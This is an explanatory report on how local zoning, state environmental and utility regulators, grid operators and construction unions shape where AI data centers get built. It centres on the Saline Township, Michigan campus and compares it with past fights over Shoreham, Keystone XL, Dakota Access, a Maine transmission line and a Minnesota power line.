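# How construction unions, utilities and local governments shape where and how fast AI data centers are built

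## What permissions does a data center need, and who can refuse them?

An AI data center is a group of very large, warehouse-like buildings that hold the computer chips companies use to train and run AI models. The biggest data centers use as much electricity as a large city, so they need a strong connection to the power grid, as well as a lot of land and thousands of construction workers.

No single authority in the United States approves a data center. A town or county decides how the owner may use the land. A state agency issues environmental permits, a utility agrees to supply power, a state commission reviews the terms, and a regional grid operator helps determine whether the transmission network can carry the load. Any of them can slow a project, but only some can stop it. Which ones can depends on state law, the local zoning code and how far along the project is.

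The developer Related Digital is building a campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Saline Township, Michigan, a farming community of about 2,300 people south of Ann Arbor. The campus will draw about 1.4 gigawatts, as much as a million homes.

| Step | Who decides | Time in Saline | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Private owners | Began in spring 2025 | Sends the developer to another seller |
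| Zoning | Township board | Eight weeks from first briefing to a "no" vote, five more to a settlement | Stops the project there, unless a court or a higher government reverses it |
| Air and wetlands permits | State environmental agency | About sixteen weeks from the request for an early start | Usually leads to a redesign and a new application |
| Power contract | Utility, then state utility commission | Six weeks | Delays: the utility can apply again with a full hearing |
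| Grid connection | Utility and regional grid operator | No public date | Usually delays, until someone builds the missing equipment |
| Property tax break | Township board | Nine months after the settlement | Raises the cost but does not forbid building |
| Construction | Contractors, under inspection | Under way by April 2026, opening planned for 2027 | A stop-work order delays |

The approval process in Saline was probably quick, because the commission used a shortened procedure for the power contract and the township settled its lawsuit within weeks. A full hearing or a trial can add many months.

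### Land and zoning

Developers first secure land privately, often with an option to buy it later at an agreed price, which lets them hold a site cheaply while they seek approvals. In Saline, company representatives approached farmer Dennis Wilkin while he was planting soybeans and offered him a large sum for his 287 acres, according to Bridge Michigan's *From soybeans to servers*. The township board heard about the plan in mid-July. By early September, Related Digital had an agreement to buy 575 acres, according to The Sun Times News' *Saline Township reviews data center rezoning at special meeting*.

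Companies often use code names and subsidiaries at this stage. The Saline campus appears as "Project Mitten" in state permit papers, and the customer on its power contract is Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary. Some companies also ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Commissioners in Monroe County, Georgia, voted against signing one for Google, according to 41NBC's *As data centers eye Monroe County, officials look to other communities*.

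Zoning is the closest thing a local government has to a veto over a data center. A zoning code divides a locality into districts and lists what owners may build in each. McElfish (2024), in slides for the Environmental Law Institute, describes three routes to zoning approval. Where the code permits data centers "by right", staff check the plans against written rules without a vote. A special exception, which many places call a special or conditional use permit, requires a public hearing. A rezoning, which changes the permitted use of the land, also requires a hearing.

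The AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits*, a guide for local campaigners and officials, argues that by-right approval leaves a town very little to bargain with because officials cannot attach conditions to it. In March 2025, Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, was considering ending by-right approval in the last three districts that still allowed it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Where the local code does not mention data centers, officials decide case by case, according to the National League of Cities' *Data Centers Fact Sheet* (2025).

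The Saline farmland needed rezoning. Before the vote, the township's consulting attorney, Fred Lucas, warned the board that the township had no land designated for industry, which left it open to a claim of "exclusionary zoning". Under Michigan's constitution, a local government may not totally ban a lawful and viable land use if suitable land exists and there is a demonstrated need, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). The board still voted 4–1 against the rezoning. The developer and the landowners sued two days later, on September 12, 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*.

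The township's lawyers thought they could not win the case, and the township settled through a consent judgment, an agreement that a court enters as its own order. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that the judgment let the project go ahead in return for $4 million for farmland preservation, $2 million for a community fund and $8 million for area fire services. The refusal had lasted five weeks. It might well have held if the township had already had some industrial land on its map. Lucas had told the board that such land would strengthen its position in court.

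Residents then found the settlement hard to reopen. A zoning vote in January 2026 blocked a referendum that some of them wanted, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026), and Planet Detroit reported that a county judge refused to let a neighbor intervene in the case. Courts can also overturn local approvals. Virginia's Court of Appeals struck down a Prince William County rezoning for what would have been the largest data center campus in the world, according to News From The States' *Local governments race to attract data centers*.

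A government that wants time can adopt a moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for new "hyperscale" data centers, the industry's word for the largest ones, for 180 days so that it could write conditions with public input. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) treats the pause as a typical case among hundreds of local restrictions. States can do the same. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) reports that in July 2026 New York's governor ordered a pause of up to a year on permits for facilities of 50 megawatts or more.

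Preemption is when a higher level of government takes away a lower level's power to decide. Michigan has done this to its townships, though for renewable energy rather than data centers. A 2023 law lets the state utility commission approve large wind, solar and battery projects over local objections, and an appeals court upheld most of the commission's rules under that law in May 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court Delivers Split Ruling on Michigan's Renewable Energy Regulations* (2026). A state can also influence local decisions without taking them over. Virginia now requires localities to obtain a site assessment, covering noise among other things, before they approve a rezoning or special permit for a facility of 100 megawatts or more, under the Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026).

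### Environmental permits and power

Michigan's environmental agency, EGLE, gets involved only when a project includes something that needs a permit under state law, according to its *Data centers and environmental review*. The Saline project needed an air permit for its backup diesel generators and a wetlands permit for work in wetlands. EGLE issued the air permit on January 13, 2026, and the wetlands permit three days later (Planet Detroit, 2026).

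Refusals at this step are seldom final, because a developer that misses an emissions or wetlands standard can usually change the design and reapply. Related Digital's generators will emit about 35 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, far below the 250-ton threshold for a "major source." This is partly because the company planned for batteries and an onsite substation, which cut the number of generators it needed. To make up for the 9 acres of wetlands that the project destroys, the company will acquire nearly 14 acres elsewhere in the watershed. In October, before the permit came through, EGLE granted a waiver that let the company start installing generators at its own risk.

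A data center's power supply depends on whether the wires can carry the power and on what terms the utility will sell it. Interconnection is the study, approval and construction needed before a large customer or a power plant may connect to the grid. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a state with surplus generation may still have no room where a developer wants to build, because a particular transmission line or transformer may be the limit. Engineers therefore tend to answer a request to connect with a list of upgrades and a date, which can be years away.

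The state utility commission reviews the terms on which a utility sells electricity to a data center. An order of the Michigan Public Service Commission shows that DTE Energy, the local utility, applied for approval of its Saline contracts on November 3, 2025. The commission approved them on December 18, with conditions set out in *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025). DTE must absorb any costs of service that it cannot recover from the data center, and in a supply emergency it must cut the data center's power before anyone else's. The contract runs for at least 19 years and requires the customer to pay for 80% of the contracted electricity even if it uses less. The commission also told DTE to propose a large-load tariff, which is a standing rate and contract for very big users, usually with minimum payments, deposits and exit fees.

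All this happened *ex parte*, meaning without a formal hearing in which other parties could give evidence. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, wanted a contested case with testimony. The commission denied requests for a rehearing, finding that she and the other petitioners lacked standing (T&D World, *Michigan Public Service Commission Approves Six Energy Storage Projects Totaling 1,332 MW*). She appealed to the state Court of Appeals and filed her brief in August 2026 (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE's Saline Data Center*, 2026). Neither side is asking whether the campus should exist. The commission has no authority over where anyone builds a data center or over its water use.

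The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission, and regional grid operators run the high-voltage network and the wholesale power markets under its rules. In June 2026 FERC ordered the six operators under its jurisdiction to justify or change their rules for connecting data centers and other large users. The orders left retail electricity sales, siting and construction to the states, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

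PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia's data centers, wanted to curtail power to large users that did not bring matching new generation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan in October 2026, partly because it intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed studying large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

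### What each party gains or loses

The building trades unions, which represent electricians, pipefitters, laborers, carpenters and other construction workers, benefit early in a project. The companies behind the Saline campus promise 2,500 union construction jobs and 450 jobs on site, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026). Most of the unions' work ends when the building opens, and they lose nearly all of it if the project is refused at the zoning stage. The electricians' union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, opposes moratoria and asks for labor standards instead, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

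A Michigan bill would bar the utility commission from approving a special power contract for a data center unless the builders work under a project labor agreement (PLA) or another union contract. A PLA is a contract signed before hiring that sets wages, hiring and dispute rules for everyone who builds one project. A Minnesota bill would give data centers tax breaks only if they pay the prevailing wage, the minimum pay rate that a government sets for a trade in an area on public or subsidized projects.

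An investor-owned utility like DTE that serves a data center gains a huge customer and a reason to build more equipment, on which it earns its profit. The risk is that the customer leaves before paying for that equipment. A cooperative utility belongs to its customers, and in many states its elected board sets rates with little or no review by the state commission. In those states, the board's meetings may be the main place to object.

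Local governments have to deal with the trouble a data center brings before they receive the tax revenue. Related Digital estimated that Saline Township's annual property tax revenue would rise from about $754,000 to nearly $3 million by 2028. The township clerk, Kelly Marion, who cast the only vote in favor of the rezoning, told Bridge Michigan, "None of the board members wanted the data center."

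State officials have different interests. Governor Gretchen Whitmer backed the Saline project while the attorney general fought its power contracts, and the commission's task is to keep other customers from paying for the project. Grid operators worry about reliability once the campus is running. In July 2026, a transmission line fault in northern Virginia caused more than 3 gigawatts of data center load to drop off the grid, the largest such event on record according to Mughees and colleagues. Voltage rose across the region until operators restored normal conditions.

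Residents are also divided. Three farmers in Saline stood to become very rich, and Wilkin noticed that neighbors had stopped waving. The neighbors face construction traffic immediately, and many expect noise and higher electricity bills later. In some places, residents' groups negotiate a community benefits agreement, a binding contract in which a developer promises money, jobs or protections in return for support. Saline's $14 million resembles such a deal, but it came out of a lawsuit that the township had given up fighting.

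### Why the order of steps matters

A council that hears objections before it grants permits is deciding whether to allow the project. Miklian argues that after granting them, the council has to justify its decision, and discussion gradually shifts to the project's terms. By then the developer has usually bought land and signed contracts, so it has more reason to fight for the site.

A vested right is a developer's legal right to finish a project under the rules in force when it got its permit or when substantial work began, depending on the state. A county that bans data centers in June generally cannot stop one that received its building permit in March and has already poured the foundations.

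This is why developers benefit so much from secrecy at the start. Only three months passed between the Saline board's first briefing and the settlement, and most opponents had heard of the plan only in August or September. The next big local vote, in July 2026, was about a tax break, and construction was already well under way. The consent judgment required the township to grant one. Oracle wanted half off its property taxes for 12 years, based on a $43 billion valuation of the project. The board made the tax break much smaller by using the $4.8 billion figure from the settlement, and added a "clawback" that lets governments demand the money back if the companies break certain promises, Michigan Public reported. This was a considerable win for a township of that size, but the board could no longer vote on the building itself.

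The order of approvals varies, and a project can still be stopped late. For Google's 1-gigawatt campus in Van Buren Township, near Detroit's airport, state regulators approved the power contracts first (Allnutt, 2026, *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center*). About two weeks later, the township's planning commission approved the site plan, which fixes the layout of the buildings. That was the last major permitting hurdle, according to House (2026, *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center*). But by November 30 Wayne County had halted work at the site, and advocacy groups were expecting a statewide moratorium from the state's incoming administration (Blitchok, 2026, *Oracle exec says tech industry mishandled Saline Township data center rollout*).

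## How did coalitions decide earlier fights over power plants, pipelines and power lines?

Opponents stopped big projects at a late stage long before anyone proposed an AI data center. On Long Island, east of New York City, they kept a finished nuclear power plant from ever selling electricity. Elsewhere, builders completed pipelines and power lines that judges, voters or farmers had held up for months or years. Four of these fights involved much the same parties as the one in Saline Township: a company with a large project, construction unions, local governments, landowners and state regulators. Two of the four projects were abandoned, and the others went into operation.

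### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), the island's investor-owned utility, announced in April 1965 that it would build a nuclear plant for $65–75 million. It chose a site at Shoreham, on the north shore of Suffolk County. The plant's cost then rose much faster than its size, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996) and News 12's *Power of the People*.

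| Year of estimate | Planned size | Cost | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 540 megawatts | $124 million | 1973 |
| 1969 | 820 megawatts | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973 | 820 megawatts | $560 million | 1977 |
| 1977 | 820 megawatts | Over $1 billion | 1980 |
| Final | 809 megawatts | $5.6 billion | Never opened |

Almost everyone in local office backed the plant at first. Greg Blass, then a young lawyer in the area, remembered officials as "hell-bent" on the tax revenue it would bring to the school district, town and county, according to The Suffolk Times' *A look back at the Shoreham nuclear plant protest, 40 years later* (2019). Many Shoreham residents also wanted the plant, partly for the taxes and partly because they worked at a nearby national laboratory or an aerospace company and were comfortable with nuclear technology. The local school district joined LILCO's side in a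 federal lawsuit against the county, *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Pol. v. Suffolk Cty* (1985).

The building trades wanted nuclear construction work. Southern Exposure's *Anti Union Pro Nuke Contractors* reports that labor made up 35 to 40% of the cost of a nuclear plant in the late 1970s, compared with 25% for a coal plant. Construction crews could earn as much as $400 million on an average reactor. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, officially favored nuclear power, but *Labor and nuclear power* reports that up to 42% of union members and their relatives opposed new plants. The coal miners' union and the Teamsters also challenged the industry.

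The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 changed the politics of Shoreham. On June 3, some 15,000 people gathered at the site, and police arrested 571 of them. Blass ran for the county legislature that year as a protest candidate and, to his own surprise, won. Voters in nearby Riverhead rejected another plant LILCO proposed, at Jamesport, and unseated the town supervisor who had supported it. Opponents kept going door to door and running candidates. Mike Dawidziak, a political consultant who worked for them, told News 12 that the county legislature went from 16–2 in favor of Shoreham to 17–1 against.

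The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), not the county, had the power to license a reactor. But after Three Mile Island, the NRC wanted a tested plan for evacuating the area around a plant, and local police and officials normally took part in the test. In February 1983 the county legislature voted 15–1 that nobody could evacuate the area safely. To leave Long Island, people on its eastern tip would have had to drive back past the plant and through New York City. The county refused to take part in the planning, and New York's new governor, Mario Cuomo, ordered state officials not to take part either.

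LILCO's head of emergency planning, Matthew Cordaro, insisted that the company could protect the whole island. The local congressman, Bill Carney, called the evacuation argument "bogus" and a way of frightening people. By January 1986 the dispute had reached the White House, where Roberts (1986), in *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, explained the county's refusal to the president's counsel. (The author was John Roberts, now chief justice of the United States.)

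Meanwhile, LILCO ran the reactor at up to 5% of capacity in the summer of 1985, which made the plant radioactive and so more expensive to abandon. According to the Comptroller, management still thought a full license was likely and that further delay would only raise the cost. Federal officials tested LILCO's evacuation plan in 1986 without the county's participation, and company employees played the emergency workers.

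In late 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that a utility could assume local authorities would help in a real emergency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. A licensing panel accepted this "realism" argument the next year, as the Los Angeles Times' *Panel OKs License for N.Y. Nuclear Plant* reported. The NRC granted the full license in April 1989, after the county had held it up for years.

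By then it hardly mattered, because LILCO also needed the state, whose Public Service Commission controlled its rates. In December 1985 the commission ruled that management's mistakes had caused $1.4 billion of the cost, which LILCO could not recover from customers. Customers were already furious because some had waited up to two weeks for power to return after Hurricane Gloria hit the island in September. The Chernobyl disaster followed in April 1986.

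That July, the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority, a public corporation with the power to buy LILCO or to seize it for public use, with payment, by eminent domain. LILCO's board rejected three offers in the spring of 1988. On February 28, 1989, the company agreed to sell Shoreham to the authority for $1 and never to run the plant. In return, the state would restore LILCO's finances through yearly rate increases, most of them between 4 and 5.4%.

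Cordaro called this a "sweetheart deal" and a "no-brainer" for the company. Richard Kessel, who worked for Cuomo and later chaired the authority, told the Long Island Press that the licensed plant would have operated if the state had not made the deal. A contractors' association, several pro-nuclear petitioners and the federal government went to court to stop the closure. They lost at the New York Court of Appeals in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo* (1991).

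The delay cost LILCO about $30 million a month in carrying costs on the finished plant, mainly interest on its debt. A year of delay cost more than the company's 1969 estimate for the entire plant. But the county can't have caused most of the overrun. The estimate had already passed $1 billion in 1977, six years before the evacuation vote, and LILCO finished major construction in the year of the vote. The company blamed changing federal rules and the inflation of the 1970s, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham*.

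Customers paid most of the cost of Shoreham. The Comptroller put their share of the construction cost at $4.2 billion, spread over 40 years, and another $965 million went to closing, decommissioning and owning the plant. In 1994 the average household paid $424 for Shoreham, almost a third of its electricity bill. LILCO's rates were the highest in the country that summer, at about twice the national average. Shareholders absorbed $1.4 billion, less a tax deduction, and went without dividends for five years.

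### Keystone XL and Dakota Access

Keystone XL was a proposed pipeline from Alberta's oil sands to Nebraska, where it would connect to lines running to the Gulf Coast. Because it would cross the border, it needed a presidential permit, which the Canadian company TransCanada, later renamed TC Energy, applied for in 2008. The president could refuse the permit simply by finding that the project was not in the national interest.

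Construction unions strongly supported the pipeline. In testimony to the Senate, the Laborers' International Union of North America (LIUNA, 2015) expected "millions of hours of work" for its members and called the pipeline a "life-line". The plumbers and pipefitters also backed it. Environmental groups worried about the climate opposed it, as did several tribes and Nebraska ranchers worried about their groundwater and about losing land to eminent domain. Some unions whose members would not build the pipeline, such as the transit workers, also opposed it.

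The split among the unions over the Keystone XL pipeline became very bitter in January 2012, when President Obama, given 60 days by Congress to decide, denied the permit. LIUNA's *Statement on Keystone XL Pipeline Decision* (2012) gave the score as "Job-Killers, two; American workers, zero". Six unions joined the Sierra Club and other environmental groups in supporting the president, Common Dreams (2012) reported.

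Two days after the denial, the Laborers' union (LIUNA, 2012) left the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups. The alliance had taken no position on the pipeline, according to a Politico report quoted by Daily Kos, but the union left because other members had opposed jobs for Laborers. Its president, Terry O'Sullivan, said the divide in the labor movement was as wide as the Grand Canyon.

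TransCanada applied again with a new route through Nebraska. The state's governor approved the route in January 2013, to LIUNA's relief (LIUNA, 2013). Landowners challenged the law he had used. In January 2015 four of the seven judges on Nebraska's supreme court agreed with them, but the state constitution requires five votes to strike down a law, so the route survived. Congress then passed a bill to approve the pipeline, and Obama vetoed it. In November he refused the permit again. LIUNA's *The President Has Thrown Working People Under the Bus of His Legacy* (2015) called the process a "seven-year circus of cowardly delay".

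By this time TransCanada had raised its cost estimate from $5.4 billion to $8 billion, and oil prices had collapsed. Despite the delay, the company returned to the project when President Trump issued a permit in 2017, and again when he issued a second in 2019 after a federal judge had blocked work under the first. Alberta's government put in more than a billion Canadian dollars, and construction began in 2020.

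President Biden revoked the Keystone XL pipeline's permit on his first day in office, January 20, 2021. LIUNA said in *Canceling Keystone Kills Union Jobs* (2021) that the decision would immediately eliminate 1,000 union jobs and prevent 10,000 more from being created. TC Energy abandoned the project in June and wrote off about C$2.2 billion after tax. Alberta's taxpayers lost around C$1.3 billion. The company sought more than $15 billion from the United States under the North American trade agreement, but a tribunal dismissed the claim in 2024.

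The Keystone XL fight may not be over. In August 2026, Trump was trying to revive the pipeline as part of a trade deal with Canada, according to Global News' *What is Keystone XL* (2026). South Bow, which owns the existing Keystone system, had already announced plans with another company for a new line from Wyoming to Oklahoma, according to Reuters' *Canada's South Bow to develop new Wyoming-Oklahoma pipeline project* (2026).

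The Dakota Access pipeline had much the same supporters and opponents, and it went into operation. It runs about 1,170 miles from North Dakota's oil fields to Illinois and cost about $3.8 billion. The building trades and the AFL-CIO supported it, while the nurses', transit workers' and communications workers' unions opposed it. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe feared that a leak would pollute its drinking water, and in 2016 thousands of people camped near its reservation to block construction.

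Dakota Access needed no presidential permit because it does not cross a national border. States approved nearly all of the route. In late 2016, the main federal permission it still lacked was an easement, a right to use someone else's land, for a short stretch under a Missouri River reservoir. The Army refused it on December 4, after crews had built most of the pipeline. Trump took office seven weeks later and told the Army to hurry. The Army granted the easement in February 2017, and the pipeline began commercial service in June.

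The tribe later won in court when a federal judge found the Army's environmental review inadequate and, in July 2020, ordered the company to shut down the pipeline. An appeals court agreed that the Army had to do a full study but let the oil keep flowing in the meantime. North Dakota spent about $38 million policing the protests, and in 2025 a judge ordered the federal government to repay most of it.

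Both pipelines needed approval from the federal executive, which the Obama administration refused and the Trump administration granted. At that point, Dakota Access needed only a few more months of work, so its owner could finish it before the next change of president, while Keystone XL still had hundreds of miles left to build.

### The New England Clean Energy Connect

Massachusetts wanted hydroelectric power from Quebec. It first chose a transmission line through New Hampshire, but that state's siting committee rejected it in 2018. Massachusetts then picked the New England Clean Energy Connect, a 145-mile line through western Maine that can carry 1,200 megawatts. Central Maine Power and its parent company, Avangrid, would build it, and Massachusetts electricity customers would pay for it.

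The electricians' union and Maine's AFL-CIO supported the line for the construction jobs. Governor Janet Mills endorsed it after the developers and Hydro-Québec, which would supply the power, promised Maine benefits worth about $260 million over 40 years. Many people who lived, hunted or guided visitors in the woods along the route opposed it. They disliked cutting a new corridor through the forest so that another state could meet its climate goals, and Central Maine Power was already unpopular for its billing and service.

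These residents were allied with NextEra, Calpine and Vistra, which paid for much of the campaign against the line. All three companies owned power plants in New England that would earn less once cheap Canadian electricity arrived. The developers and Hydro-Québec spent even more, and the two sides together spent about $90 million, a record for a Maine referendum.

The line had all its main permits by January 2021, and construction started that month. Opponents had tried to hold a referendum in November 2020 that would have ordered the state utility commission to reverse its approval. Maine's highest court kept it off the ballot, ruling that voters' power to make laws did not let them decide an individual case for an agency.

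The opponents rewrote their proposal as a law banning large transmission lines in the upper Kennebec region, which the route crossed, and made the ban retroactive to 2020. On November 2, 2021, 59% of voters approved it. The developers sued the next day. Later that month they stopped work, and the state suspended their environmental permit. By then the developers had spent more than $400 million.

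The central issue in the lawsuit was whether the developers had a vested right to finish. In August 2022 Maine's highest court ruled that the new law could not stop them if, relying on their permits, they had done substantial construction in good faith before the vote. Opponents argued that the company had rushed the work to beat the referendum. In April 2023 a jury unanimously sided with the developers, and crews resumed work that August.

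If the opponents had drafted their first proposal as a law and won in 2020, the developers would have had no construction to point to and probably a much weaker case. The ten months of building between the two dates helped the developers more than their advertising did.

The new line could not run at full power until NextEra, a rival, replaced a circuit breaker at its Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire. This gave NextEra another way to slow the project, and it fought with the line's developer over the terms for years. In 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NextEra to do the work. The line went into service in January 2026.

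During the fight, construction costs rose from about $950 million to roughly $1.5 billion. Massachusetts agreed to let the developers recover about $521 million more from electricity customers, who could not vote in the Maine referendum.

### The Minnesota power line

In the early 1970s, two groups of electric cooperatives decided to build a coal plant in North Dakota and a high-voltage line to carry its power about 440 miles to a station near Minneapolis. The two groups together supplied 34 local cooperatives and expected to be 665 megawatts short by 1978. The federal Rural Electrification Administration, which had been financing rural power since the 1930s, lent them money at low interest.

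The line would cross the land of 476 owners in Minnesota. A consulting firm had chosen the route by scoring how important it was to avoid each land use, with high scores for airports, highways and wildlife areas and zero for farmland. So the line ran diagonally across fields, where the towers would get in the way of irrigation equipment and spraying. Farmers also worried about their health and their livestock. They saw little reason to put up with any of it when much of the power would go to the cities.

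The farmers had some success with their counties. In August 1974 Grant County's board agreed to a 90-day pause, and in November it began requiring a special permit for high-voltage lines. Farmers in neighboring counties organized too. But Minnesota passed a Power Plant Siting Act that same year, and in April 1975 a state council used the act to take over the choice of route, after which counties could not refuse the line.

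Officials gave opponents a chance to speak at 48 meetings in Minnesota alone, more than for any earlier power line in the state. They issued the construction permit in June 1976. Judges in two counties temporarily halted work that year, but Minnesota's supreme court upheld the state's decisions in 1977.

Many farmers then tried to stop the line physically. They parked tractors in front of survey crews, piled boulders around the holes for the towers and ran chainsaws so the surveyors could not hear each other. One drove upwind of a crew and turned on his manure spreader. In January 1978 Governor Rudy Perpich sent in more than 200 state troopers, nearly half the highway patrol. About 8,000 people marched against the line in March. Alice Tripp, a farmer who helped lead the protest, ran against Perpich in that year's Democratic primary and lost.

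Workers put up the last tower in September 1978, and the line went into service in August 1979. By then, saboteurs who called themselves "bolt weevils" had begun unbolting towers and shooting out insulators, and they eventually brought down more than a dozen towers. The federal lender took ownership of the line in 1980, partly to make attacks on it a federal crime.

The cooperatives' customers paid for the line, the security guards and the repairs through their electricity bills. Demand was also lower than the cooperatives had forecast, so for a while they sold the surplus power to other utilities. But the cooperatives ended up paying farmers more for the land, and a 1977 state law gave owners the right to make a utility buy the whole farm instead of just the strip under the wires.

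### What decided the outcomes?

| Fight | Did opponents have a formal veto? | Did costs rise during the delay? | Was the building side united? | Had work begun? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoreham | No, the NRC licensed the plant without the county | Yes, by about $30 million a month | Yes, until LILCO settled | Finished | Never opened |
| Keystone XL | Only through a president who agreed with them | Yes, from $5.4 billion to $8 billion | Construction unions yes, other unions no | Yes, in the last year | Cancelled in 2021 |
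| Dakota Access | Only through the Army, for about two months | Yes, according to the company | Construction unions yes, other unions no | Mostly built | Running since 2017 |
| New England Clean Energy Connect | Voters seemed to, but a jury's verdict defeated it | Yes, by more than half | No, rival power companies fought it | Ten months of work | Running since 2026 |
| Minnesota line | Counties had a say until the state took over | Yes, from security, repairs and land payments | Largely, though some customers resented the cost | No, when the counties objected | Running since 1979 |

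How much early construction protects a project depends on the permission behind it. LILCO lost even though its power plant was complete. TC Energy had crews at work when Biden revoked its permit, which allowed the president to cancel it at any time. In Maine, ten months of construction saved the project because the developers' permits had no such clause and the court recognized a vested right.

Every one of these projects became more expensive while people fought over it, and the outcome depended on whether the owner could get someone else to pay. The Minnesota cooperatives could pass costs on to their own members, and the Maine developers got more money from customers in Massachusetts. LILCO needed the state's permission to raise its rates, but the state wanted the plant closed.

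The more united side did not necessarily win. The Shoreham nuclear plant failed despite support from the utility, the building trades, the contractors, the local school district and the federal government. The Maine power line went ahead even though three large power companies funded the campaign against it. The labor movement split in almost the same way over the Keystone XL and Dakota Access pipelines, but only Dakota Access was built. Construction unions may well have won votes in Congress for Keystone XL, but they could not force a president to approve it.

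Who held a formal veto explains these outcomes better, but not fully. The president had one over Keystone XL and used it to stop the pipeline, and the Minnesota farmers lost after their counties lost their veto. But Suffolk County had no veto over the Shoreham nuclear plant, which never opened, and Maine's power line is running even though voters passed a law to block it.

One explanation fits all four fights, and Dakota Access too. A project died when its owner needed something that only a government opposed to the project could provide. Only the president could issue Keystone XL's permit. The NRC could license Shoreham, but only the state could raise LILCO's rates or rescue the company from its debts. In the other fights, someone could overrule the refusal: a state council in Minnesota, a new president for Dakota Access, and the courts in Maine.

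This explanation is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. In 1983 few people could have known that New York would buy a nuclear plant for a dollar. Suffolk County's refusal did not win the fight, but it kept the plant closed long enough for a hurricane, the Chernobyl disaster and a governor's change of position to affect the outcome. Kessel told News 12 that the plant would probably be running today if the county legislature had not taken such a strong stance. Delay can also help builders, as it did for Dakota Access, which the Army refused an easement a few weeks after Trump won the 2016 election.

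With only four main cases, other explanations could fit as well. The cases are also not typical, because people remember them for being long, expensive and dramatic. Projects that are dropped after a few angry meetings, or that receive their permits without a fight, rarely have books written about them. Few people outside Long Island, for example, have heard of two other LILCO projects. The company gave up on a reactor at Lloyd Harbor in 1970, about a year after proposing it, because residents objected, and its two reactors at Jamesport never got past the planning stage.

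We can infer almost nothing about an ordinary project's odds from the fact that two of the four projects failed. Estimating those odds would require counting all the proposals, including those that drew little attention. The famous fights probably also make opposition look slower and more expensive than it usually is, because people forget the quick, cheap refusals.

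## Why do construction unions support data centers, and what does their support achieve?

Construction workers lose their jobs whenever they finish a building. A union electrician or pipefitter then usually goes back to the hiring hall, where the union's local branch lists members without work and sends them to contractors. Todd Vachon, a labor researcher at Rutgers University, pointed out in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) that if there is no construction, these members live on unemployment benefits until the benefits run out. Members therefore judge the branch's officers largely by how much work is coming.

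Union finances also depend on hours worked. Contractors typically pay into pension, health and training funds for every hour a member works, and many locals collect part of their dues as a percentage of wages. Apprentices need hours on projects to qualify, so a local without projects has little reason to take them on. Boilermakers Local 154 in southwestern Pennsylvania recruited no apprentices for four years as power plants in the area shut down. It is now putting together a class of more than 200 because data centers need so much electricity, according to *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026).

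Opponents often point out that most of the jobs a data center creates are temporary. Jason Shedlock, president of Maine's building trades council, was troubled to hear lawmakers dismiss a project for this reason. He told Plautz (2026), in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, that construction "is about a string of temporary jobs". Erik Hann, an electricians' union officer in Ohio, also expects years of maintenance and upgrades. "Even after they're done, we never leave," he said in CBCTC's *Building trades leaders answer data center concerns*, an Ohio union publication.

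### How much of the work is data centers?

In a few places, data centers have become the main source of work for union construction workers. Union officials told Levy that data centers provide at least half the hours worked by members of the electricians' Local 26, which covers the Washington, D.C., area, and at least 40% of the hours worked by building trades members around Columbus, Ohio. The Columbus council has 23,000 members, and their total hours have tripled since 2023. An apprentice in the city's electrical local put that local's share at 60% in Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026).

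Press estimates of data centers' share of U.S. construction spending range from 2.3% (Bloomberg Law) to nearly 30% (Plautz), but the true share is far below 30%. The U.S. Census Bureau counts data centers as offices, and its *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) put spending on all private offices at an annual rate of $145.6 billion, or 6.7% of the $2,186.1 billion total for all construction. Plautz's figure may be a growth rate mistaken for a share, since data center spending rose 28.1% in the year to April, according to Contractor's *Data Center Investments Boost Nonresidential Construction Despite Private Sector Decline*.

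The 2.3% figure was right for April, based on the numbers available then, but it is now out of date. *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026) reported that data center spending had reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion by October. Total construction spending was $2,215.7 billion, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Total Construction Spending* (2026), so data centers made up about 4.7% of it. BD+C's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* (2026) notes that the data center figure excludes the servers and racks inside the buildings. It also excludes the power plants that utilities and developers are building to supply the data centers.

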